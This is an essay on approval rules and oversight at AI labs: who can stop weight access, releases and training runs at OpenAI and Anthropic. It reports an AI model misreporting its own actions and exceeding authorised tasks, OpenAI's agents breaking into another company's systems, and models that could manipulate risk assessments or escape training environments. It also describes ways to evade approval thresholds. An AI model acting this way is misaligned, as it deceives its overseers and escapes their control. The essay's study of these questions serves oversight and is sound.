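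People at Anthropic replied that the standard did exclude this threat, and that insiders could include people at a cloud company with authorised access. They also thought a cloud company was unlikely to steal from its own customer. The standard's wording gives some support to each side. It lists "internal employees" among the groups it covers, which suggests Anthropic's staff. But it defines the excluded insiders by their access to systems that process the weights, which could include people in a cloud company's data centre.

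The two sides also disagreed about whether such a theft was technically possible. Cloud companies design some systems so that their own operators, however senior, can't read a customer's data. Critics doubted that these protections would withstand a skilled team with unlimited physical access. The SL5 draft partly supports the critics, noting that makers of commercial AI chips don't require their security features to withstand physical attacks. Neither the critics' doubts nor this gap in chip security shows that anyone could have taken Claude's weights unnoticed.

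Anthropic requires its partners to have equivalent security controls, including approval for access to deployed models. But if a cloud executive could extract the weights despite these controls, an Anthropic approver could not prevent it by refusing access. A lab has to count everyone who controls a machine that runs the model, including people at other companies, to work out how many people must agree before someone can copy it.

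### Who appoints custodians and changes the system

Under the SL5 draft, the lab assigns a vetting level to every job and screens the people who fill it. The lab's chief security officer or a site manager certifies the protected buildings. All of these people normally answer to the lab's leaders, who could therefore influence who becomes or remains a custodian.

Monitoring could make custodians more hesitant to refuse requests. NIST's guidance on insider threats recommends watching for signs such as disgruntled behaviour and conflicts with colleagues. Under the SL5 draft, risk indicators can lead the lab to suspend someone's access. Such monitoring may well catch a thief, but a custodian who repeatedly objected to the chief executive's requests could look much the same in a personnel file. The lab could then remove the custodian as a security risk without admitting that it was punishing a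 refusal.

The draft leaves open whether the government should help with vetting. If an outside agency decided who could be a custodian, the lab's leaders would find it harder to fill the role with loyal people. But custodians might then depend on the agency, which could block or withdraw their clearance. The draft discusses government help mainly as a way to find spies, so it doesn't address this trade-off.

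Control over the access system is as important as control over access to the weights. RAND treats both access to the weights and changes to security code and configuration files as sensitive. Anthropic requires extra reviews for some changes to the code that protects its weights, and gives named teams responsibility for critical parts. It also uses Claude to help review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files.

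AI review could catch mistakes that a tired engineer would miss. But if people also relied on it for the access system, whoever controlled the reviewing model could influence what they approved.

Anthropic's controls also had exceptions and bypasses in May 2025, and the company listed reducing them as future work. Exceptions are normal in a large system, and these may have had nothing to do with the two-person rule. But a leader who wanted to override the controls would start with exceptions like these, since someone has already approved them.

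RAND's level 5 would remove one common override through an "irrecoverable key policy", which bans any alternative way to recover the keys that protect the weights. The operators of the internet's root key could drill open the safe-deposit boxes if the key holders were missing, but a lab with this policy would have no such fallback. If too many people lost their keys, the lab could lose a model worth billions of dollars, so it would be tempted to keep a spare copy under weaker protection. RAND warns that a thief could then ignore the main system and take the spare.

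## Approving deployment: OpenAI's safety board and its successors

A lab that keeps its weights secure can still release a model too early. OpenAI has had formal checks on releases since at least 2022, beginning with a safety board it shared with Microsoft, then its lead investor. It later added an internal advisory group and a committee of directors. Microsoft bypassed the joint board at least once. According to testimony and press reports, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, misstated what that board had approved or did not need to review. The directors' committee can now delay a launch, but it relies on the executives it oversees for much of its information.

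### The joint safety board

In October 2015, two months before OpenAI's founders announced the organisation, Altman proposed a "Safety Board" that would serve as a "second key" for releases. The Verge (2026) lists the proposal among the exhibits in OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit, which went to trial in California in spring 2026.

OpenAI and Microsoft later created the Deployment Safety Board to review new models before release. It also reviewed some additions to existing models. Microsoft was putting OpenAI's models into its own products, including the search engine Bing, so a check inside OpenAI alone would have missed some releases.

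The published accounts do not list the board's members or give the number who had to agree. They also don't describe a technical lock that kept a model offline until the board approved it. Microsoft evidently had no such lock for Bing, since it ran a version of GPT-4 there without the board's approval.

One clear advantage of a joint board over an internal one is that neither Altman nor Microsoft could dismiss the other's employees. But both companies stood to profit from a release, which put them in a similar position to the students who rolled dice in pairs and lied more when both gained from a match.

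The board also lacked a settled standard for judging models. In a deposition for the lawsuit, former OpenAI director Helen Toner compared making AI models to alchemy. Lopatto, who covered the trial for The Verge, reports that Toner described the safety board's methods as becoming "somewhat less slapdash" over time. Without an agreed test, an approver can struggle to justify a refusal, especially when two large companies want to launch.

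### The GPT-4 test in India

In 2022 Microsoft tested an unreleased version of GPT-4 on Bing users in India before the safety board had approved it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, made the test public in June 2024 through the New York Times. Warren and Trahan, two members of the US Congress, noted in a letter to Altman that Microsoft had first denied the test and then acknowledged it.

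A second former employee, Rosie Campbell, described the incident under oath in 2026. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, she said the model did not present a huge risk, but she objected to the precedent because she wanted safety processes that people knew OpenAI was following reliably as the technology grew more powerful. Under cross-examination, she conceded that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's company xAI.

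OpenAI may have opposed the test. Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarises the New Yorker's April 2026 investigation of Altman, by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, as reporting that OpenAI advised against the test and Microsoft went ahead anyway. If that is right, the requester was a partner company with its own access to the model, and OpenAI's disapproval did not stop the test.

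Kokotajlo also claimed that the safety board learned of the test from reports of Bing behaving strangely, and then did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing the model more widely. This is one former employee's account, and some of it is secondhand. But it raises a problem beyond the missing approval. Once a company has launched a model and nothing terrible has happened, approvers who object must ask it to withdraw a working product, which is harder than refusing beforehand.

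OpenAI's directors apparently learned of the test by accident. Keach Hagey reported in the Wall Street Journal in 2025 that an employee stopped a director in a hallway after a long board meeting and asked about the breach in India. Management had not mentioned it during the meeting. The directors did not sit on the safety board, but they were responsible for overseeing the executives who dealt with Microsoft.

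Toner testified that this lack of information was common. Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* reports her testimony that directors first heard about ChatGPT's November 2022 launch from social media, which would have left them little chance to object beforehand.

### What directors and executives heard about approvals

Around the end of 2022, Altman reportedly told the directors that the safety board had approved three somewhat controversial enhancements to GPT-4. Hagey wrote that Toner asked for proof and found that the safety board had approved only one of them. The New Yorker's version is consistent with this. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy* relays Farrow's summary, in which Toner requested documentation and found that the most controversial features had not been approved.

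Both accounts are journalism rather than court findings and may rely on some of the same sources. Neither establishes what Altman believed when he spoke. He could have misunderstood a report from his staff or treated an informal discussion as an approval. In either case, the directors would have acted on a false statement if Toner had not asked for the records.

Mira Murati testified about a similar episode from her time as OpenAI's chief technology officer. According to Peters, in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*, Altman told her that the legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the safety board. She checked with Jason Kwon, a senior executive who had led the company's lawyers, and his account did not match Altman's. She then sent the model to the safety board. Futurism's *Under Oath* reports that when a lawyer asked whether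 Altman had been telling the truth, she replied "no".

Claiming that a model is exempt from board approval is an easier way to bypass the board than falsely claiming that it approved the model, because an exemption explains why no paperwork exists. If someone claims approval, others can ask to see the paperwork, as Toner did with Altman.

The evidence for these events varies in quality:

| Claim | Main evidence | What remains uncertain |
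|---|---|---|
| Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India before approval | Campbell's testimony, Kokotajlo's account and Microsoft's reversal | Who at Microsoft authorised the test |
| OpenAI advised against the test | The New Yorker, as Madhyamam Online relays it | Who gave the advice, and how firmly |
| Altman told directors that the safety board had approved features it had not | Reporting by the Wall Street Journal and the New Yorker | Whether he knew the statement was wrong |
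| Altman wrongly told Murati that lawyers had exempted a model | Murati's testimony | Whether he had misunderstood the lawyers |

Some of the people behind these accounts have reasons to be critical of Altman. The New Yorker drew on memos by Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei, who both left OpenAI to found their own AI companies, as Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) notes. Murati now runs a competitor too. Toner was one of the directors who dismissed Altman in November 2023, before staff and Microsoft pressed for his return. Musk, who brought the lawsuit, owns another competitor, and OpenAI argued that he was mainly trying to undermine the company, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

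OpenAI has disputed the former directors' wider criticism. In May 2024 Toner said on a podcast that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so directors could not tell how well those processes worked. Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, responded that an outside law firm had reviewed Altman's dismissal and found that it did not result from concerns about product safety or security. His response concerned the directors' motives and did not address whether the safety board had approved all three enhancements.

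### How to detect a missing approval

The directors could have caught a false claim of approval by checking it against the safety board's records. If they had checked one claim in five, chosen at random, they would have had a 20% chance of catching a single false claim and an 89% chance of catching at least one of ten. Spot checks therefore work well against habitual careless reporting but poorly against a leader who misstates one important approval and is accurate about everything else.

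The process would be safer if approvers sent each decision directly to the directors, who would treat an approval as missing until they received it. Requests for exemptions could follow the same route, with the lawyers explaining their reasons in writing to the safety board. This would add little work, since a lab makes only a few major releases a year.

The India test could have escaped such a system because Microsoft ran the model without anyone needing to claim that an approval existed. To detect a skipped approval, someone has to compare the list of approvals with an independent list of the models that outside users can reach. Engineers could generate the second list from the computers that run the models, provided that the people requesting releases could not edit it. At a lab with partners, the list would also have to include models running on the partners' computers.

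This comparison can detect a skipped approval only after launch. To prevent one, the computers that serve a model would have to block outside use unless they held valid signatures from the approvers. Chips that can prove which software they are running would help, as they would in the access system that the SL5 draft describes. The approval would have to specify the permitted features and settings as well as the weights, because a lab can add tools, let customers fine-tune the model or remove a filter without changing the original weights file.

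Murati and Toner caught the disputed claims without any such technology, by asking a second person or looking at the records. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* reports Murati's wider complaint that Altman would say one thing to one person and the opposite to another. Approvers can discover this by comparing what a leader has told each of them. Conversation is more useful here than in Schikora's bribery game, where both officials had the same information and wanted the same deal.

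These checks also depended on a director's right to see the records and a senior executive's access to the head lawyer. A junior engineer given the same assurance by Altman might have had no way to verify it, and would have risked more by asking.

### Who advises, who decides and who can stop a launch

In December 2023, OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework, a set of rules for managing severe risks from its models. Lokmat Times reported that the framework gave OpenAI's directors a veto over risky releases. OpenAI also promised regular safety drills to test its procedures against the pressures of its business and culture.

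The framework created a Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI staff. In an update on its voluntary safety commitments, OpenAI (2025) describes the group as a cross-functional body that evaluates risks and safeguards and makes recommendations to leadership. Under the April 2025 version of the framework, the chief executive or someone he designates makes the final decision, including whether to accept any remaining risk. Leadership also appoints the group's members.

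Leaders therefore don't need the advisory group's approval to release a model; they can hear its advice and release the model anyway. A recommendation against release may still influence them, partly because a written warning would be embarrassing if something later went wrong. But that influence depends on someone outside the leadership eventually seeing the warning.

OpenAI's directors created a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. At first it only advised the full board, as GZERO Media's *OpenAI announces next model and new safety committee* explains, and Altman was a member. In September 2024 OpenAI turned it into an oversight committee without him. Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair, and OpenAI announced that the committee could delay a release until the company had addressed the committee's safety concerns.

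| Body | Power over a launch | Who appoints it | Who informs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Advisory Group | Recommends | OpenAI's leadership | Internal safety teams |
| Chief executive or his delegate | Decides | The directors appoint the chief executive | The advisory group and other staff |
| Safety and Security Committee | Can delay or halt | The directors | Company leadership, with reports on technical assessments |

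The committee is considerably more independent than the advisory group. Its chair has a career outside OpenAI, much like the volunteers who help operate the internet's root key. Altman cannot dismiss him on his own authority. Altman sits on the board that appoints the committee, but he has only one vote.

When OpenAI reorganised its for-profit business in October 2025, the attorneys general of Delaware and California obtained commitments that preserved the safety committee's role. The committee can halt a release even if the model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds. OpenAI would risk a dispute with both attorneys general if it tried to remove this power, whereas ICANN could revise the rules for its key ceremonies through an internal committee.

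OpenAI's committee can stop a launch, but its approval is not required, so a launch goes ahead unless the committee acts. If executives fail to mention a release, or call it a minor update, and the committee says nothing, the release goes ahead as if the committee had approved it.

This difference is more serious because of how the committee gets its information. Under OpenAI's 2024 announcement, company leadership briefs the committee on safety evaluations for major releases. The directors who learned about ChatGPT from social media also had legal power over the chief executive, including the power to dismiss him, but they did not know soon enough what he was doing.

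The committee receives technical reports and could also learn from the people OpenAI consults outside the company. Before launching GPT-4o in 2024, OpenAI worked with more than 100 outside testers, who tried to make the model misbehave. According to OpenAI's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, they had access to different versions of the model for several months. Testers like these would be more useful to the committee if they could report to it directly, without OpenAI's executives summarising their findings. The committee could also hire its own technical staff, who would need access to the test results and the models.

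OpenAI could turn the committee into an approver with a simple rule that forbids a major release until a majority of the committee has signed its consent, with the evidence attached. Kolter and his colleagues would then have to act before each launch, which would take much more of their time than intervening occasionally. They might respond by approving almost everything after a short briefing, much as the Sydney nurses skipped the independent part of their checks. Limiting the rule to the most capable models would reduce that risk, but executives could then argue about which models qualified.

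### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that internal tests had found more deceptive behaviour in the model than in its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. The new model misreported what it had done in some tests, and it tended to go beyond the tasks users had authorised without checking with them.

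Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that improving a model's behaviour involves trade-offs. Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, which relays the Wall Street Journal's report, gives the example of "laziness", a tendency to give up at obstacles. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models, but it sometimes tried to use outside tools and services when this could be unsafe. Training that makes a model more persistent may also make it less likely to stop at a limit.

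The decision was a real setback for OpenAI. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at completing demanding work without help, and OpenAI announced the decision one day before its annual developer conference. The setback was probably smaller than it would have been for a company with nothing else to sell, because OpenAI had added two other models to its GPT-6 range the week before, and a spokesperson told reporters that more would follow soon.

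Reports attribute the decision to OpenAI without naming who made it. Jain gave the public explanation, but she may not have had the final say. If OpenAI followed its 2025 framework, Altman or his delegate decided after receiving advice. Jain's team and the Safety Advisory Group could have recommended against the release, but neither had formal power to block it.

The Safety and Security Committee could have delayed the release against Altman's wishes, but none of these reports mentions it doing so or threatening to. It may have objected privately, or the executives may have expected an objection and decided first. The executives may equally have decided on their own, since they had strong reasons for caution that month. OpenAI's models had broken into another company's systems in July, Altman had just endorsed calls for slower AI development, and OpenAI had paused some training. The model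 was also known for exceeding its authority, so releasing it would have been hard to defend.

The episode is good evidence that OpenAI's internal tests can change a launch decision. It is much weaker evidence that an approver could have restrained the leadership, because the leadership appears to have agreed with the result. A case in which Altman wanted to release a model and the committee stopped him would be more informative. OpenAI could reveal such cases by publishing, after each major launch or cancellation, what the advisory group recommended, who decided and whether the committee intervened. Waiting some months to publish would protect commercial secrets.

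Even a binding veto over release would leave the model available inside the company. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* quotes Jain saying that OpenAI wants development to be safe in both settings but has "an extremely high bar" for models it ships to users. A higher bar for public release is reasonable when the main danger is that millions of people will misuse a product or rely on it too much. But a committee that reviewed only launches might never learn how leaders were using an unreleased model.

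## Approving large training runs: Anthropic's two signatories and OpenAI's safety cases

A rule on training runs takes effect earlier than a release review, so it could stop leaders from building a system they intended to use in private. Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause training if its safety measures fell behind, and by 2025 it had made its chief executive and one other officer responsible for judging whether they had. It dropped the promise in February 2026. OpenAI paused some of its training in August and September that year, and has proposed requiring a written argument for safety before frontier reinforcement learning runs continue.

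### Which runs need approval

Labs measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations a computer performs. In a policy framework, Anthropic (2026) proposes that governments regulate developers whose models take more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train and who either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A lab could use the same FLOP threshold to decide which of its own training runs need approval.

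Suppose a lab requires approval for any single run above 10²⁵ FLOP, and call a tenth of that amount one unit. It could then build a model in seven runs without asking anyone:

| Run | Units used | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Initial training | 8 | 8 |
| Continued training on newer data | 8 | 16 |
| Five rounds of reinforcement learning, 3 units each | 15 | 31 |

Training the finished model took more than three times the threshold, though no single run reached it. The team may not have been trying to avoid the rule, since labs often improve an existing model instead of starting again.

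The lab could apply the threshold to the running total instead. The model would need approval a quarter of the way through the second run, when the total passes 10 units. But every later change, even a trivial correction, would also need approval, and approvers would soon be signing requests without reading them. A better rule would require new approval each time the total grows by a set factor. If the factor is two, the lab needs approval at 10 units and again at 20, early in the second round of reinforcement learning. If the factor is four, the lab doesn't need a second approval until 40 units, so the first approval covers all five rounds.

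Labs have used both factors to decide when to test a model. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework called for testing dangerous capabilities at least every time effective training compute doubled, according to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) set the factor at four and required a new assessment after six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements.

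Effective compute adjusts raw compute for better methods. If a new technique lets a model trained with 8 units of compute perform like an older one trained with 16, its effective compute is 16. Anthropic estimated that between about 2018 and 2024, raw compute grew 4.2-fold a year, better algorithms contributed a further factor of 2.8, and improvements after the main training contributed a factor of 3. Together, these estimates imply that effective compute grew about 35-fold a year. The factor of 3 was an informal guess, but if the estimates are roughly right, a rule that counts only raw compute misses more than an eightfold improvement every year.

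At a growth rate of 35 times a year, effective compute quadruples about every 20 weeks. A six-month limit would let it grow about sixfold between assessments. If AI-assisted research doubled the pace of progress, the same limit would allow 35-fold growth, so a calendar-based rule becomes looser as research speeds up. Basing the rule on effective compute would keep it equally strict, but at that doubled pace approvers would have to make decisions twice as often.

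A threshold based on capability would depend on what the model can do, however many runs produced it. Anthropic anticipates a move in this direction in its framework for governments, because the compute needed to train a dangerous model may fall. But a lab has to train a model at least partly before anyone can test it, and whoever interprets the results also decides whether the approval rule applies. Anthropic (2026) determined in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the company's threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgments than it would like.

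Measures of compute and capability leave out the conditions in which a model trains. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks in an environment, such as a set of maths problems or a copy of a company's network, and training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. A lab could require approval for any environment that gives the model internet access, lets many copies of it communicate, or rewards it for breaking into computers, even if the run is very small. Connecting one new tool could make an approved environment much riskier, so the approval should list the tools and lapse if someone adds another.

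| Threshold | What it can miss | How a team could avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Compute in one run | A model built up over many runs | Split the run |
| Growth in effective compute | A small run that teaches a dangerous skill | Underestimate the gains from better methods |
| Capability | Skills that the tests fail to reveal | Test late, or interpret the results generously |
| Training environment | Dangerous behaviour learned from ordinary tasks | Describe the environment too narrowly |

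A lab could require approval when a run meets any of these thresholds. It would be safer if someone outside the requesting team kept the running total and classified the environments, because otherwise the team would decide which of its own runs to submit for approval.

### What Anthropic's two officers decide

The first version of the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's rules for managing catastrophic risks, came close to making safety a condition of training. Anthropic (2023) committed to pause scaling whenever it could not comply with the safety measures its models required. "Scaling" included better algorithms as well as more compute, so the company could not avoid a pause by training more efficiently. Anthropic also said that other companies' dangerous models would not justify dangerous models of its own.

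Under the policy as it stood in May 2025, staff tested a model and then wrote a report arguing that its capabilities were far enough below a dangerous level. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer judged whether the argument was good enough. If they decided it wasn't, the company had to add stronger safeguards, and the same two people judged a second report on those. Anthropic also promised to pause a training run if the model became as capable as one that required ASL-3 security and the company did not yet have that security in place.

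This resembles a two-person rule, and it remains in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July. The two officers give final approval to each risk report and make the "ultimate determination" on any resulting development or deployment plans. The policy has no procedure for resolving a disagreement between them. The natural reading is that either can block approval, but the chief executive could argue that a deadlock leaves the decision with him. The policy also doesn't specify who appoints or can dismiss the other officer.

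Sam McCandlish held the second post until October 2024, when Jared Kaplan took over. Both are co-founders of Anthropic and were also senior technical executives, McCandlish as chief technology officer and Kaplan as chief science officer. A co-founder understands the research and would be harder to push aside than an ordinary engineer. But he belongs to the leadership that the rule would need to restrain, and he probably gains financially when the company succeeds. To approve a training run, the chief executive needs the consent of only one other person, a colleague with much the same interests.

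The officer also has several jobs that would be better separated. He approves decisions, can propose changes to the policy, interprets it when its meaning is disputed, and receives reports from staff who think the company has broken it. Staff can report to someone else instead, and the policy requires a way for complaints about the officer to reach a board member. It doesn't require this for complaints about the chief executive.

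### The board and the trust

The two officers also have to tell Anthropic's board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that the company consults on changes to the policy, about any decision to proceed. In 2025 they had to do this "before moving forward". Under the July 2026 version, they do it "promptly" after approving the risk report, so a director who disagrees has to ask for a reversal instead of objecting beforehand.

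Anthropic also requires the board and the trust to approve the report when a decision to proceed depends heavily on marginal risk, the argument that its models add little danger because competitors' models are dangerous anyway. Four parties would then have to agree instead of the usual two, which is a much stronger check. But the policy doesn't say who decides whether the argument plays a "major role", so that probably falls to the Responsible Scaling Officer as a question of interpretation. Anthropic handles redactions better. Any one of the chief executive, the officer, the board and the trust can declare that a public risk report leaves out too much, which triggers an outside review if the report covers the most capable models. The board and the trust could have the same power to declare that an argument relies on marginal risk.

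None of this requires anyone to approve a particular training run before it starts. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, covering its released models and the riskiest of those it uses internally, so a run could begin and end between two reports. The officer must approve "relevant" development decisions, but the policy does not define how large a run must be, or what kind of environment it must use, to count as relevant.

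| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes the final decision | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The same two, plus the board and the trust if marginal risk plays a major role |
| When the board and the trust hear of it | Before the company proceeds | Promptly after approval |
| When training must stop | When a model needs ASL-3 security that is not in place | Only in certain situations that depend on competitors |
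| Who can change the policy | The board, after consulting the trust | The board, after consulting the trust |

Anthropic recognises the chief executive as a possible threat, but only in its recommendations for the whole industry. It thinks that once AI can largely automate research, a lab should be able to argue that even malicious insiders with the highest access could do little catastrophic harm. It expects this to require controls on everyone "up to and including the company's CEO". Its own plans for that stage are weaker, and include keeping logs of all critical development work and using AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by insiders. Logging could expose a chief executive who misused a model, but it would not stop him from acting without anyone's consent.

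### How the pause commitment disappeared

When Anthropic announced the policy in 2023, it said the board would have to approve any change after consulting the trust. In the 2026 text, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose the changes, so the people the policy restrains can draft a weaker version, and only the board can stop them. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust* argued that the board could lawfully dismiss the chief executive for the public good even at great cost to shareholders, but doubted that the trust would be a meaningful check.

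Anthropic revised the policy eight times between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. Some early changes brought it closer to the company's existing practice. A review in 2024 found that one set of tests had finished three days after a three-month deadline. The new version extended the interval to six months, which Anthropic said would avoid rushed, lower-quality testing. In May 2025, the month it activated its ASL-3 protections, the company narrowed the standard so that it no longer covered theft by employees who can request access to the weights. It argued that the few employees capable of stealing a model had little effect on the risk. Both changes may have been sensible, but they also made the policy easier for Anthropic to comply with.

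In February 2026, version 3.0 went much further and removed the commitment to pause. Anthropic's main reason was that the danger from AI depends on what every leading developer does. It argued that if Anthropic stopped while others continued, the labs with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. Williams and Freund give a second reason in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Under the old policy, admitting that a model had reached a threshold could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause, which gave the company an incentive not to admit it.

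Williams and Freund, who write for the research organisation GovAI, worry that the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. Breaking the pledge would have attracted public criticism and perhaps the attention of regulators. Anthropic could also have given a credible warning by keeping it, because a company that gives up revenue is more convincing than one that publishes a worrying report and carries on. Some people also felt misled, because Anthropic had let them believe that the pledge was binding.

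The pledge had been conditional for some time. In 2023 Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless competitor about to cause a global catastrophe. By May 2025 the exception was broader, and a footnote allowed weaker safeguards if any competitor was about to pass a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection. Williams and Freund are less concerned about the change than some other critics, partly because the pledge was already conditional and partly because they had never thought a pause likely. They conclude that it is better to be honest about constraints than to keep a commitment the company would not follow, and they value the new risk reports, though Anthropic still largely assesses itself.

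The argument about competitors has some force as a reason to continue training, because one lab's pause could leave a less careful lab in the lead. But it doesn't justify letting the same two people decide when to continue. Anthropic could have dropped the unconditional pause and still required the board's signature for its largest runs. Williams and Freund suggest a similar requirement, that the board approve deployment of models above a certain capability level, and think it would be a relatively small burden.

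The February change was public, which is better than a secret breach, but it still shows how leaders can remove a restriction without violating it. One remedy would be to delay any weakening of the rule by, say, six months, so that nobody could change it to suit a run they already had in mind. Another would be to require the trust's consent instead of its advice. In April 2026 the company took a smaller step, giving the trust the power to request outside reviews of risk reports and to approve the reviewers.

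Anthropic kept two narrower commitments to delay development of "highly capable" models, those that cross its threshold for automated AI research. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments, it will delay until it matches them. Both commitments require Anthropic to judge its competitors from incomplete information.

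These commitments may already be relevant, because Anthropic told investors in November that it had met this threshold. Shortly before, it had judged that its newest released model did not meet it, so it is unclear which model, if any, counts as highly capable. Anthropic also revised the threshold in April and again in July, when it clarified that AI's contribution would not count if overall progress was steady or slowing.

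### OpenAI's pauses and restarts

OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning in August 2026, held its largest planned run until 28 August, and paused training again in September. Such delays set back a company competing to build the best model, so they are good evidence that its leaders took the problems seriously. They are much weaker evidence that anyone could restrain those leaders, because an executive who orders a pause can usually also end it.

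The restart is therefore more informative than the pause. The directors' safety committee can delay a release, but restarting a training run is not a release. If OpenAI applied the launch rules in its 2025 Preparedness Framework to the August restart, Altman or his delegate could have authorised it alone, even against the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation. A rule that restrained him would need to name someone else who had to sign. It would also need to require a record of what had changed since the pause, so that an approver could refuse if nothing had changed.

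The newer *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI (2026) published in May, does little to close this gap. It explains how OpenAI's practices fit new laws in California and the European Union, with the Preparedness Framework still as the foundation. Its risk assessments apply to models deployed externally and, in some cases, to models deployed internally, where the concern is that a model might circumvent oversight. A model halfway through reinforcement learning may not be deployed in either sense, although it is already acting in its training environments.

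Approving the run would also not settle what people may do with the finished model. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) recommends that labs test their most advanced systems for covert pursuit of the wrong goals before using them internally. It also proposes a board to oversee decisions about internal use and a separate team to help enforce those decisions through technical monitoring. Such a board could also review training, since a lab that uses one model to train the next has no clear boundary between use and development. The board would still need members whom the chief executive could not replace.

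### A safety case needs someone who can reject it

OpenAI has proposed requiring labs to have a safety case before they continue frontier reinforcement learning runs. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, describe a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a particular context. Safety-critical industries developed the method. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies it to deployment and to development, which includes training and fine-tuning.

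For a reinforcement learning run, the main claim might be that the model will not reach any outside computer during the next four weeks. The lab could support it with four narrower claims:

1. The training machines have no route to the internet.
2. The model cannot obtain passwords for other systems.
3. Monitoring will reveal any attempt to get out.
4. Staff can stop the run before such an attempt succeeds.

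Each claim needs its own evidence, such as results from security staff trying to escape the same environment. How far approvers should trust the case also depends on how the claims combine. If the argument needs all four claims to be true, and each has an independent 95% chance of being true, the argument has only about an 81% chance of holding (0.95⁴). The case is far stronger if the claims describe separate barriers, any one of which would be enough, but a single mistake, such as an incorrect network map, could defeat several barriers at once.

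A written case would give approvers a stated standard to judge against, which OpenAI's joint board with Microsoft lacked. An approver could refuse because the second claim had no evidence, without having to prove the run was dangerous. A chief executive would also find it harder to dismiss that objection as excessive caution.

However, the lab's own staff would normally write the safety case, so an approver who reads only the finished document sees their argument before forming a judgment. Someone also has to decide how much risk is acceptable. If the chief executive sets that standard, appoints the reviewer and accepts the case, the lab has a better record of its reasoning but no additional approver.

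Anthropic warns that once AI can automate research, it may do much of the work behind risk assessments and may also be able to manipulate the results. The company recommends very high standards of evidence at that stage. An approver would then need some tests that the model under review had not designed, run or summarised.

Anthropic has partly moved in the opposite direction from OpenAI's proposal. Its 2025 policy required an "affirmative case" on the risks from misaligned models (those that pursue the wrong goals) once AI could automate an entry-level researcher's job. Version 3.0 of the policy removed that requirement, though Anthropic still recommends that the whole industry make a strong argument for safety. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic's risk reports may contain some of the same analysis.

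### What approvers could have known in May

Even an independent approver can judge only from the information available at the time. In that summer's incident involving OpenAI's agents, the first signs appeared in May, but people did not understand them until July. If a large run had needed approval in June, honest approvers with every report might well have read the signs as the engineers did and agreed to continue. A third or fourth approver reading the same reports would have added little.

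Approvals that expire would have helped more. With a four-week limit, a run approved in early June would have needed renewal in July, when approvers might have better understood what the signs meant. They could also have required a list of unexplained behaviour with every renewal, so that they kept seeing an odd result from May until someone explained it. The drawback would be frequent delays, since most odd results in a large experiment probably have harmless causes.

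The same delay is a problem for the waiting period Anthropic announced in November. Fourteen days after training would have been too short, because interpreting the signs took from May to July. Anthropic could strengthen the rule by extending the wait while any warning sign remains unexplained, and by letting someone outside the research team decide when the explanation is good enough.

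## Giving an approval key to someone outside the lab

An outsider holds an approval key only if they can stop a lab's work, rather than just see it or report on it. An evaluator who reads every test result and publishes a damning account of a training run can't prevent the run, although leaders may be more careful if they expect such an account. In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI let several outside groups see and report on some of their work, but gave none of them the power to stop anything. Several proposals would give outsiders that power through a contract, a law or the chips that train the models.

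### Evaluators inside Anthropic

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing "employee-like access". They would verify that the company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and the finished models. He compared them to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

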